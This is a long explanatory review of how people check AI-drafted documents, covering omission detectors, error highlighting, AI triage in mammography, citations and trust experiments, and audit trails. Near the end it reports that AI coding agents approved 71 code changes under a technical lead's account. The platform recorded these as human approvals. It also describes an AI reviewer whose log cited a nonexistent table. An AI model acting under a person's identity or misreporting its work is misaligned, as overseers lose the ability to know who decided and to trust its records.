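Fox and colleagues tested whether language models used as critics can find omissions in consultation notes. They paired each faulty note with the same note without the fault and recorded how often a critic gave the faulty one a lower score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Eight versions of the critic scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions and having critics vote did not make them useful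 for finding omissions in individual notes.

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Both had trouble when a note mentioned a finding somewhere other than its proper place.

These rates are too low for a system in which people review only the flagged notes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The more sensitive version would flag 74 of them and miss 126. A note that passed the check would still have a 14% chance of lacking an important fact, compared with 20% before the check. A hospital could use the flags to help its reviewers, but it could not reasonably tell them to skip the notes that passed.

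Checks work better when a clinician has decided what the text must include. Grolleau and colleagues had several models vote on whether summaries contained key facts, then compared the result with the majority verdict of seven physicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models' vote scored 0.81 and a single physician scored 0.67. But physicians had chosen the facts for each patient beforehand, which takes time and requires them to know the case.

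### How false alarms use up time

In the example of 1,000 notes, the check would also flag 50 complete notes, so about three in five flags would be useful. Flags, like a reviewer's own suspicions, become less reliable when errors are rare. If a better scribe left only 20 notes incomplete, only about one flag in nine would be useful. A hospital that improves its drafts therefore also needs a check with fewer false alarms, or its reviewers will spend most of their time checking complete notes.

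False alarms are acceptable when people can dismiss them quickly and missing an item would have serious consequences. MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development* reports a test in which two models from 2024 screened 4,377 abstracts for a guideline on Crohn's disease. They selected 418, including all 25 relevant trials, so people would read about 17 abstracts for each relevant one. The models took 48 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for manual screening. At the manual pace, reading the 418 abstracts would add about an hour and a quarter, for a total of about two hours.

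A check on longer or more difficult material can create more work than an organisation can handle. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) ran a series of checks on 56,198 web pages, which produced 21,452 items for people to review. At five minutes each, these would take one person about a year of full-time work, and nobody knows how many are real errors. The system also gave 37,983 pages low priority. When Möller had a model re-examine 300 of these, chosen to include riskier pages, it flagged possible problems on 100. Lowering the threshold for review would catch more of these problems but lengthen the queue.

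In a German test, people could quickly check the errors that two AI models flagged. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, had AI check 28 cancer guidelines that experts had written and updated in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high then filtered the list. The researchers verified every remaining flag, which took 10 to 15 minutes per guideline. The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, mostly in grammar and spelling, so each took less than a minute to check. Running both models cost under 50 cents per guideline.

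Most guidelines also contained substantive errors. One had a mistake in the formula for a leukaemia risk score, which could have led doctors to classify a high-risk patient as low-risk. Human reviewers had missed the mistake before publication.

Knauer and colleagues describe the models' precision as high but don't report what percentage of flags were useful. Without that figure, another guideline group can't predict how much time it would spend on false alarms. They also didn't reread the guidelines in full, so the number of errors that both models missed is unknown. Because the second model worked from the first one's list, it could remove false alarms but was unlikely to find much that the first had missed.

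### Highlighting likely errors

Software can mark suspicious passages in documents people are already reading, instead of deciding which documents they read. Readers may then still notice errors that the software misses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment by MIT and Accenture in which business researchers at Accenture wrote two company profiles using text from ChatGPT. They could consult any sources. One group saw the plain text. Another saw likely errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of content from the prompt that the model had left out. A third group saw these markings plus purple highlights on text that was probably correct.

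| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first and second profile | – | Not significant | 43% and 61% |

Participants without highlights also missed more errors than those who had them, by 31% in the first task and 10% in the second. Also highlighting correct text made the work much slower and did not help people find more omissions.

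The gain for omissions is large, but a real tool might not match it. The experiment shows how useful good highlights are, but people helped to place them, so it doesn't show how well software can produce them. The omitted items also came from the prompt, so the tool had a list to check the output against. It would be much harder to produce a similarly useful list from a hospital record, because a summary rightly leaves out most of the record. Highlights did not significantly change participants' stated trust in language models.

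Professional translators had a more mixed experience with highlights in *QE4PE* (2025), a study by Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues. In the study, 24 translators corrected a model's Italian or Dutch translations of English texts. Some saw no highlights, and others saw highlights based on a model trained to find translation errors, the translation model's own uncertainty, or passages that other translators had changed. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, for example by reversing the meaning of a statement or changing a number.

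Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors, but no type of highlight made them consistently faster. With highlights, two-thirds of them worked more slowly on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds worked faster on social media posts. Translators may have to look up a medical term to correct it, whereas a clumsy phrase is quick to fix. Highlights based on other translators' changes were only slightly more useful than the automated ones.

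The translators mostly didn't think the highlights helped them find errors. Several called them a distraction because the marked words were often fine. Some noticed that the highlights missed errors, so they went back to checking every sentence. That was probably wise, but it removed any chance of saving time. Only three translators worked with each type of highlight in each language, so individual differences could explain some of the results.

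The display can also discourage people from looking further. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that checks diabetes risk reports against the patient's data. If it finds a discrepancy, such as a report of rising blood glucose when the record shows stable levels, it opens a panel with both versions, and the physician can accept or override the result. If every check passes, the panel stays closed and the physician sees only the word "Verified". This saves space and attention, but it doesn't prompt the physician to consider what the checks don't cover.

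### Mammography

Breast screening in Sweden provides the best evidence that software can safely decide how much human review a case receives. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial of almost 106,000 women between 2021 and 2022, an AI system that analyses images gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

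*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group were diagnosed with cancer between a normal result and their next screening. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI method was not substantially worse.

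Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. This cut the average number of readings per mammogram from 2 to about 1.1, which explains nearly all of the saving. The trial therefore supports using AI to replace many second readings, but it did not test what happens if no radiologist looks at a mammogram.

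A Norwegian study of past mammograms gives some idea of that risk. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* calculated that if radiologists had skipped the mammograms with the lowest AI scores, they would have read 54% fewer and missed 15 of the 949 cancers found at screening, or 1.6%. In a screening programme that finds five cancers per thousand women, missing 1.6% would mean about eight more missed cancers per 100,000 women. By comparison, Nowak and colleagues' system removed 43% of fields from human review and let through 15% of the wrong values.

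Some evidence suggests that many screening mammograms could eventually go without a human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists.

Hospitals can't assume that automated checks on written drafts will work as well as those in mammography. Mammography software answers one narrow question about an image, and researchers can test it on large numbers of women. If it misses a cancer, the woman usually develops symptoms or has another screening, and the programme can count the miss. When a discharge summary omits a diagnosis, the patient may come to harm without anyone tracing it back to the summary. A hospital would need to audit unflagged summaries regularly to learn how many errors its checks miss.

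### Machine-checked mathematics

For mathematical proofs written in the language Lean, a program verifies that each step follows from the assumptions. This is about as reliable as a check can be, so nobody has to review the steps by hand. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) gives an example from a project to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The original statement ordered a sequence of points by their distance from zero. The translation ordered them by their horizontal position, which made its assumptions contradict each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem was worthless. Every model that Mei and Douglas asked to compare the two versions judged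 the translation faithful.

A mechanical test found the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. Mei and Douglas also use a program that puts numbers into both sides of an equation to check whether the sides match. In one public dataset, this numerical test flagged 41 statements that were labeled correct, and all 41 had real defects. These programs don't rely on a model's reading of the text, so they can catch errors that several models share.

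Mei and Douglas combined the mechanical tests with two kinds of model review and tried them on 471 statements, many of them deliberately wrong. Of the statements that passed, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 alone reviewed them. The combination caught 23 more errors but also flagged 50 more correct statements. Mei and Douglas accept these false alarms because another AI agent handles simple cases, such as a wrong sign convention, and every correction goes through the checks again. Human experts get the harder cases, including those where the original book has a misprint, because the correct formal statement then fails the comparison with the book and only an expert can approve it.

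## What source links, explanations and confidence scores do to trust

Automated checks can't yet identify which written drafts are safe to leave unreviewed, so reviewers still have to judge most of them. Designers try to help by adding source links, explanations or confidence scores. These features can affect how much reviewers say they trust the output, how much they check it, or how often they accept wrong answers, and one of these can change without the others. In the Accenture experiment with highlighted errors, for example, readers found many more omissions, but their stated trust hardly changed.

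### Citations that few people open

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured stated trust among 303 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In March 2024, each participant asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. The citations were either pages that a Google search had found for that answer or random pages from other participants' questions.

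Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so a single citation seems to have been enough to raise trust.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. Their estimates support this only weakly, because citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. The design makes the claim more plausible than those figures suggest, because a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until participants moved the mouse over its number, which they did for about 10% of the answers with citations. Irrelevance can therefore explain little of the 0.27-point gap, which may just reflect differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis also treated each person's ten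 ratings as independent, so all these differences are less certain than they appear.

Participants who looked at citations gave lower ratings. They may have looked because they already doubted the answer, or the citation may have made them doubt it. Once people had looked at random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). But seeing random citations didn't make them noticeably more suspicious of later answers.

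Hovering over a citation number reveals only a web address, so it is weak evidence that a participant looked at the source. More participants hovered at least once when they had five citations (59 of 101) than when they had one (24 of 96), but a mouse is also more likely to cross one of five numbers by accident. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, so the extra trust may have done no harm.

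### Sources and explanations compared

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured confidence, checking and acceptance in the same experiment. They asked 308 American adults recruited through Prolific eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants also saw a fictional AI's answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Each AI answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links.

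| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Participants accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

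When Theta was wrong, showing sources cut acceptance of its answers by ten percentage points, but participants who saw sources were more confident in their final answers than those who saw none. Some had good reason to be confident because they had found the right answer through a link, though more than two-thirds had accepted the wrong one. Confidence in one's own answer isn't quite the same as trust in the AI, but a company that surveyed its users about confidence might conclude that sources had made them more gullible, even though they had become slightly less gullible.

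When participants had links, they opened at least one for 26% of the answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't open the links and about 20% when there were no links. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The linked pages tended to be accurate and relevant, but when Theta was wrong, even people who opened them usually answered incorrectly.

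Being watched may also increase checking. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT, and the rate of opening sources was 64%. The two studies used different tasks, but a hospital that observes its doctors during a pilot could overestimate how many links they will open in routine use.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. An explanation can therefore expose an error, but participants still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations.

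### When an explanation lets people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations so often fail to help because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. By this argument, it matters little whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without further help, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the AI draws the route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

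Highlighting the source text can be enough to verify one AI answer but not another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted biography, that sentence is enough. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible. People reviewing research data face a similar problem when a correctly quoted number belongs to the wrong treatment group.

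Fok and Weld tested their idea against 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether a person with an AI did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other cases, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. This pattern fits their idea, but Fok and Weld presumably knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

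Fok and Weld's argument also helps explain why links do so little to reveal omissions. They imagine a person trying to find which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. Drawing the route to one exit doesn't show that the other routes are longer, so the person would need to see all three. Checking whether a discharge summary is complete is a similar problem, because links lead only to the sources of what the summary includes.

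### Making the check easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people from Prolific. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

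A highlighted route reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. The researchers think this is because finding the exit of a small maze is about as easy as checking the route, while on a large maze the route saves a lot of work.

Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") gave the same information as highlighting it but did not help, probably because following the directions was tedious. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

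These results fit Lijo's account of when checking is worth the effort. They also suggest that a link to the top of a 40-page document will help reviewers much less than a link to the highlighted sentence, which the court tool in Los Angeles provided.

Testing with mazes probably makes explanations look more useful than they would be in a hospital or a law firm. A wrong route through a maze always broke a visible rule, but a wrong statement can look reasonable next to its source. The researchers also used people's answers to infer that those people had checked the routes.

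### Evidence, verdicts and confidence scores

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied a task closer to professional review. Prolific workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The workers had passed a general competence filter but were not professional fact-checkers. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and produced a verdict and a confidence score. Nine groups saw different versions of this output and a tenth worked alone, with an average of 72 people per group.

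The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, the kind that would go to a person under a confidence threshold. The assistant was right about 60% of these. People were right 69.3% of the time when working alone and 73.3% of the time with the search results and selected quotations. No other version of the assistance improved accuracy significantly.

When the assistant's verdict was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people's accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, so the quotations did no measurable harm. People who saw only the quotations had to reach their own verdict because they had none to copy.

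Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than unassisted workers. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, even though the display warned people that the verdict could be incorrect and the evidence misleading.

When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score, but none of the reasoning, also did significantly worse than unassisted workers. People who saw only the verdict did worse too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

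A confidence score helps a reviewer only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The traffic-light ratings that AI-trained physicians saw in the trial of warnings could at least single out particular recommendations. The scores on DeepMind's 280 sentences were all 62% or lower, so they gave people little help in deciding which verdicts to reject.

Practice may also reduce the value of assistance. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. The researchers attribute the change to practice, but they didn't randomly assign anyone to practise, so the people who stayed in the pool may have been better at the task.

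These results cover whether people accepted right and wrong verdicts. They don't measure how carefully people read the quotations or how much they said they trusted the assistant.

### Researchers who trusted the model less

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface of the same name with 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. The interface links each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers, marks unsupported claims, and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

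Each participant revised two model-written drafts of about 300 words. One compared four papers about Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers while editing. Its answers came with ordinary links to source passages for one draft and with PaperTrail's claim-by-claim display for the other.

| Average result | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
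|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to the draft (1 = unedited) | 0.73 | 0.75, not significant |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5, not significant |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, but participants kept about as much of the draft as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a "trust-behavior gap". The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail also annotated the chatbot's answers instead of the draft, so participants had to apply anything they learned in one panel to the text in another.

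Nobody graded the finished texts, so the study doesn't show that participants left as many errors in them. The similarity measure counts every changed word equally, so correcting one false number affects it far less than rewriting a paragraph for style. With a sample of 26, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing.

Some of the drop in trust may have come from flaws in PaperTrail rather than in the model's answers. Participants who found PaperTrail less usable also tended to trust the model less (a correlation of 0.73), and several complained about clutter or slowness, so irritation with the interface could account for part of the drop. PaperTrail also missed some claims when extracting them from text, recovering 62% and 88% of the reference claims in tests on two scientific collections. If it misses a claim in a paper, it may label a sound answer "unsupported", and the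 reader can't easily tell this from a real error.

Among people using the ordinary links, those with higher trust edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation. The claim display may have led people to judge the text on its merits, but correlations in such a small group are unreliable.

### Users who ask for links and checkpoints

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people who used CoSLR for about 15 minutes. CoSLR drafts systematic reviews with GPT-4o, and users have to approve the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. The participants came mainly from software engineering. Forty called themselves researchers, 33 students and 10 industry professionals, and some chose more than one role.

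The survey asked respondents how far they trusted the summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for the ease of framing research questions. But 35% rated their trust in unchecked output at 4 or 5. Respondents who expected to save more time tended to trust unchecked output more (a correlation of 0.30).

Nobody measured the accuracy of CoSLR's reports, so it is unclear whether 3.02 is too high or too low. Islam and colleagues caution that a high rating doesn't prove that someone would skip a check. Researchers gave high ratings less often than other participants (30% against 43.5%), but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

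About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene manually. In written comments, participants asked for clearer links between the generated text and the papers, and for stronger manual checkpoints. These requests are sensible, but people may not open the links they are given. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 people never opened one.

CoSLR's checkpoints require only a single confirmation, which a user can give without reading anything. Islam and colleagues suggest that the most consequential stages could require the user to open a cited source or check particular claims against the evidence. They didn't test this, and people tend to dislike software that forces them to slow down.

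### From crowd workers to professionals

Most of this evidence comes from people doing short, low-stakes paid tasks online. The effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that professionals, who have patients or clients to protect, would check more. But the NASA researchers were professionals too, and lack of time still limited what they did. Time pressure could easily be worse on a busy ward.

Doctors also differ from the crowd workers in subject knowledge. A doctor who knows the patient may reject a wrong statement without opening a link, so links may prevent fewer errors than they did among the crowd workers, who often had no other way to judge a trivia answer. A doctor who has never met the patient is in a position more like theirs.

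Professional documents also contain many more statements to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the answer. At that rate, checking 30 statements in a discharge summary would add half an hour. Liang at Stanford says writing one by hand can take that long. Links to exact passages should be much faster to check, but a reviewer would still have to choose which ones to open.

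The percentages therefore aren't reliable forecasts for hospitals or courts. Professionals there probably do tend to follow wrong verdicts, since radiologists and physicians followed wrong suggestions in other experiments. It is much less clear how often professionals open source links in routine work, or whether opening them helps catch omissions.

### When lower trust is the right outcome

If a hospital adds source links and its doctors then say they trust the drafts less, the links may still be working, because readers who can see that claims are unsupported have good reason to lower their trust. Too little trust can also be a safer mistake than too much when nobody knows how often the model is wrong. In Lijo's example, underestimating the error rate wasted far more time than overestimating it.

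However, distrust also makes people reject correct answers. Kim and colleagues' participants did best on Theta's wrong answers when they had sources alone, and best on its right answers when they had sources and an explanation. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, sources alone would produce more correct answers overall only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time:

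(share of answers that are wrong) × (31.8% − 23.1%) > (share that are right) × (79.9% − 73.4%)

If the AI were right 95% of the time, participants would give the right answer about 71% of the time with sources alone and about 77% with sources and an explanation, compared with 95% if they accepted every answer. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a better AI, and a few serious errors might outweigh many harmless ones. But a feature that makes people more sceptical can do harm if most of what they reject is correct.

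Fok and Weld object to judging reliance only by whether the AI turned out to be right, because people can't know this when they decide. They propose that reliance is appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person. If an unsure person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. By this standard, lower trust was appropriate for DeepMind's 280 sentences, where the AI did worse than people working alone.

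A reviewer can also open the source instead of relying on the model's judgment or their own. If an error would be serious enough, this can be worthwhile even when the model is usually more accurate than the reviewer. Lower trust is most useful when it leads the reviewer to check the source and accept the statement if the source supports it.

A survey can't distinguish distrust based on checking sources from general suspicion, because both produce low trust scores. To tell them apart, a hospital would need to give doctors drafts with known errors, record which sources they open, and count how many correct and how many incorrect statements they reject.

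## What audit trails record and how they affect trust

A hospital can't find out which sources its doctors open unless its software keeps a record. Software can also automatically record much of the rest of an audit trail, such as the model version, the results of automated checks and the account that approved the document. It is harder to record what the reviewer did and why.

### An entry for one statement

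If a doctor corrected a sentence like the one in the Stanford draft that missed a switch between blood thinners, the entry in the audit trail might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Draft statement | "Started apixaban." |
| Source passage | Progress note, 12 March: "Stop warfarin. Apixaban 5 mg twice daily from tomorrow." |
| Model version | Drafting model 4.1, discharge prompt 7 |
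| Automated check | Passed, because the drug's name appears in the source |
| Human edit | "Switched from warfarin to apixaban." |
| Reason for the edit | The family doctor needs to cancel the warfarin prescription |
| Sources opened | Progress note of 12 March, for 20 seconds |
| Approver | Dr A. Shah, through a personal login |
| Time | Opened 14 March, 14:02; approved 14:09 |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard format for audit records. Each record would store the original draft, the changes, the result, the reviewer, the reason, any relevant policies and the time. An optional field shows whether the reviewer reworded the decision or replaced it with a different one. Without that field, a change of style and a change of treatment can look the same in the record.

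An entry like the one above is tied to a statement in the draft, so a fact the model left out has no entry. To trace omissions, the trail would also need to list everything the model read and record what the doctor added.

### During the review and years later

A doctor reviewing a summary drafted by a model mainly needs the source passage and the result of the check. A supervisor, court or regulator who wants to reconstruct the decision later also needs the unedited draft, the model version and a copy of the source as it was on the day. A live link to the source is enough for the doctor, but someone may have amended the note before an investigator opens it. If the supplier discovers that one model version handled changes of medication badly, the hospital can use the version records to find every summary that version drafted.

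Keeping audit trails creates a privacy risk. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) warns that logs can retain sensitive content and recommends limiting who can access them, what data they collect and how long organisations keep it. But early deletion can make a later investigation impossible. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied twelve weeks of AI coding agents' work at a London software startup, but could trace what the agents had done for only the last month or so because the coding tool deleted its session transcripts after about 30 days.

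### When the record is wrong

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and keeps a log as it reads. The log contains claims from the paper, open questions and notes, each with the section it came from. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, and software rejects any point that cites nothing or cites an entry that doesn't exist.

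Two expert reviewers checked 120 of these points, from 30 papers, against both the log and the papers:

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The cited log entries support the review point | 118 of 120 points (98.3%) |
| The log entry accurately reflects the paper | 150 of 172 entries (87.2%) |
| The point is supported and all its entries are accurate | 101 of 120 points (84.2%) |

A supervisor who compared the review only with the log would therefore have accepted 118 points, 17 of which relied on at least one entry that misrepresented the paper. Some of these entries gave a number from the wrong row or column of a table, usually one with complicated headings. Others gave the right number but added an explanation that wasn't in the paper. The system could also revise its entries, and in one case it marked a question as resolved by citing a table that didn't exist.

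For most papers, only one of the two experts did the checking. The model was also small, so a stronger one might produce a more accurate log, but a person would still have to open the paper to check whether the log was right.

A log can also record problems that the finished review leaves out. Fang and colleagues tested the system on papers with an inserted logical error, and its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. In some of the other cases, the system had noted the error in its log but hadn't put it in the review. A person who read the log could have caught these omissions, though reading a whole log takes time.

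Sealing a log can prove that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true to begin with. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs* separates the question of whether a log is intact from whether its contents support the claim.

At Manji's startup, a script was supposed to confirm that each code change had passed its tests, but it read the wrong status. It recorded four changes as having passed, when three had failed and no test had started on the fourth before it went in.

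Stored confidence scores can make accurate data look unreliable. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026) tested a tool that extracts figures from credit card statements and stores each one with a confidence score and a link to the document. The average score across 500 statements was 0.78, but auditors checked a sample of 20 statements and found nearly every value correct. Someone who later saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the auditors had accepted unreliable data.

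### Do fuller records improve review?

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested this with two small open AI models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, as reviewers of proposals that each chose one of seven policies. The best policy was the one closest overall to what seven imaginary people wanted, provided it didn't stray too far from one protected person's wishes. In one version of the test, the reviewer also had to record the total distance between the policy it recommended and what the seven people wanted.

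Across 288 cases, Qwen's reviews led to the best policy 23 times with the shorter record and 17 times with the fuller one. Mistral's total rose from 24 to 34 with the fuller record, but the share of its decisions that respected the protected person's limit fell from 99.0% to 94.4%. One possible reason is that software couldn't read 38 of Mistral's fuller records. In those cases the original proposal stood, even if it broke the rule.

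These tasks were artificial and the models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how a doctor would respond to a longer form. But they do show that requiring more documentation doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. Documentation also has to be readable. *FinancialAuditBench* recommends testing whether AI agents' audit documentation is clear as well as correct, because a later reader needs to understand what the agent did and what evidence it used.

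Ali had more success with a record that reviewers had to complete before overruling a proposal. When any readable recommendation took effect, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. All 96 were kept when a reviewer could replace a proposal only by completing an accurate record showing that the proposal broke the protection rule and the replacement didn't. But reviewers could then no longer improve a proposal that obeyed the protection rule but wasn't the best.

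### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. It also requires that people be able to oversee these systems, override their output and stop them. After a postponement in 2026, these duties start in December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some uses by courts, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Some drafting tools will fall outside both groups, such as those that only prepare material for a decision.

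Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, is the only use for which the Act explicitly requires logs to identify the people who verified the results. A court could therefore probably meet the logging requirement without recording who reviewed a draft.

Providers of high-risk systems must also enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this duty to be hard to enforce. They argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A log could show that a doctor had completed a training course, but not whether she was alert to this bias at the end of a night shift.

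The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, gives more detailed advice on records. Its *AI in audit* (2025) says that the file for each audit may need to include what the tool does, the versions of the tool and model, the data and prompts the team entered, and why the team considered the tool appropriate. Firms can keep central records of how they developed and tested the tool. The advice isn't binding, and the FRC warns that too much documentation can take time away from work that would do more for audit quality.

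The FRC also accepts that a team may need to document less about a tool if the team checks all of the output against the cited sources. This is sensible, but it makes evidence of the checking more important. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) similarly allows less extensive review of a tool that has done consistently well in testing. Neither allowance changes who is responsible, since "the human auditor is always accountable" (ACCA, *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*).

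The United States has no equivalent rules for AI in audits. According to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, recent changes to American standards cover technology-assisted analysis in general, and firms assume the older standards let them use AI if they validate it properly. Other amendments, in the Federal Register (2024), clarify that the partner in charge must exercise due professional care in supervising and reviewing the audit. They also cut the time for assembling the final audit file from 45 days to 14.

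Some firms worry that inspectors will focus too much on documentation. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* quotes the accounting firm RSM, which wants inspections to focus on whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas" and not just on "documentation formalities". Lawyers and doctors are also responsible for what they sign, and courts punish lawyers for invented citations, but a general duty to verify doesn't specify what record would prove that they checked.

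### What a logged approval proves

At Manji's startup, which makes software for credit analysis, approval records didn't show whether a person or an AI agent had approved a change. The company was preparing for an audit of its security controls, and from 3 October 2026 every change to its main code needed approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 changes in the next two weeks, excluding routine automated updates, had this approval. But for 71 of them, the only approvals came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account, and the platform recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead.

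Some of the 71 approvals relayed decisions made by Manji, the technical lead. Manji had left the others to the agents and kept no record of which were which. The approvals therefore don't prove that 71 human decisions were missing, but nobody can now establish who made each decision.

The platform also lost the conditions attached to approvals. An engineer approved two changes "with one precondition": someone had to fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. The platform counted both as full approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

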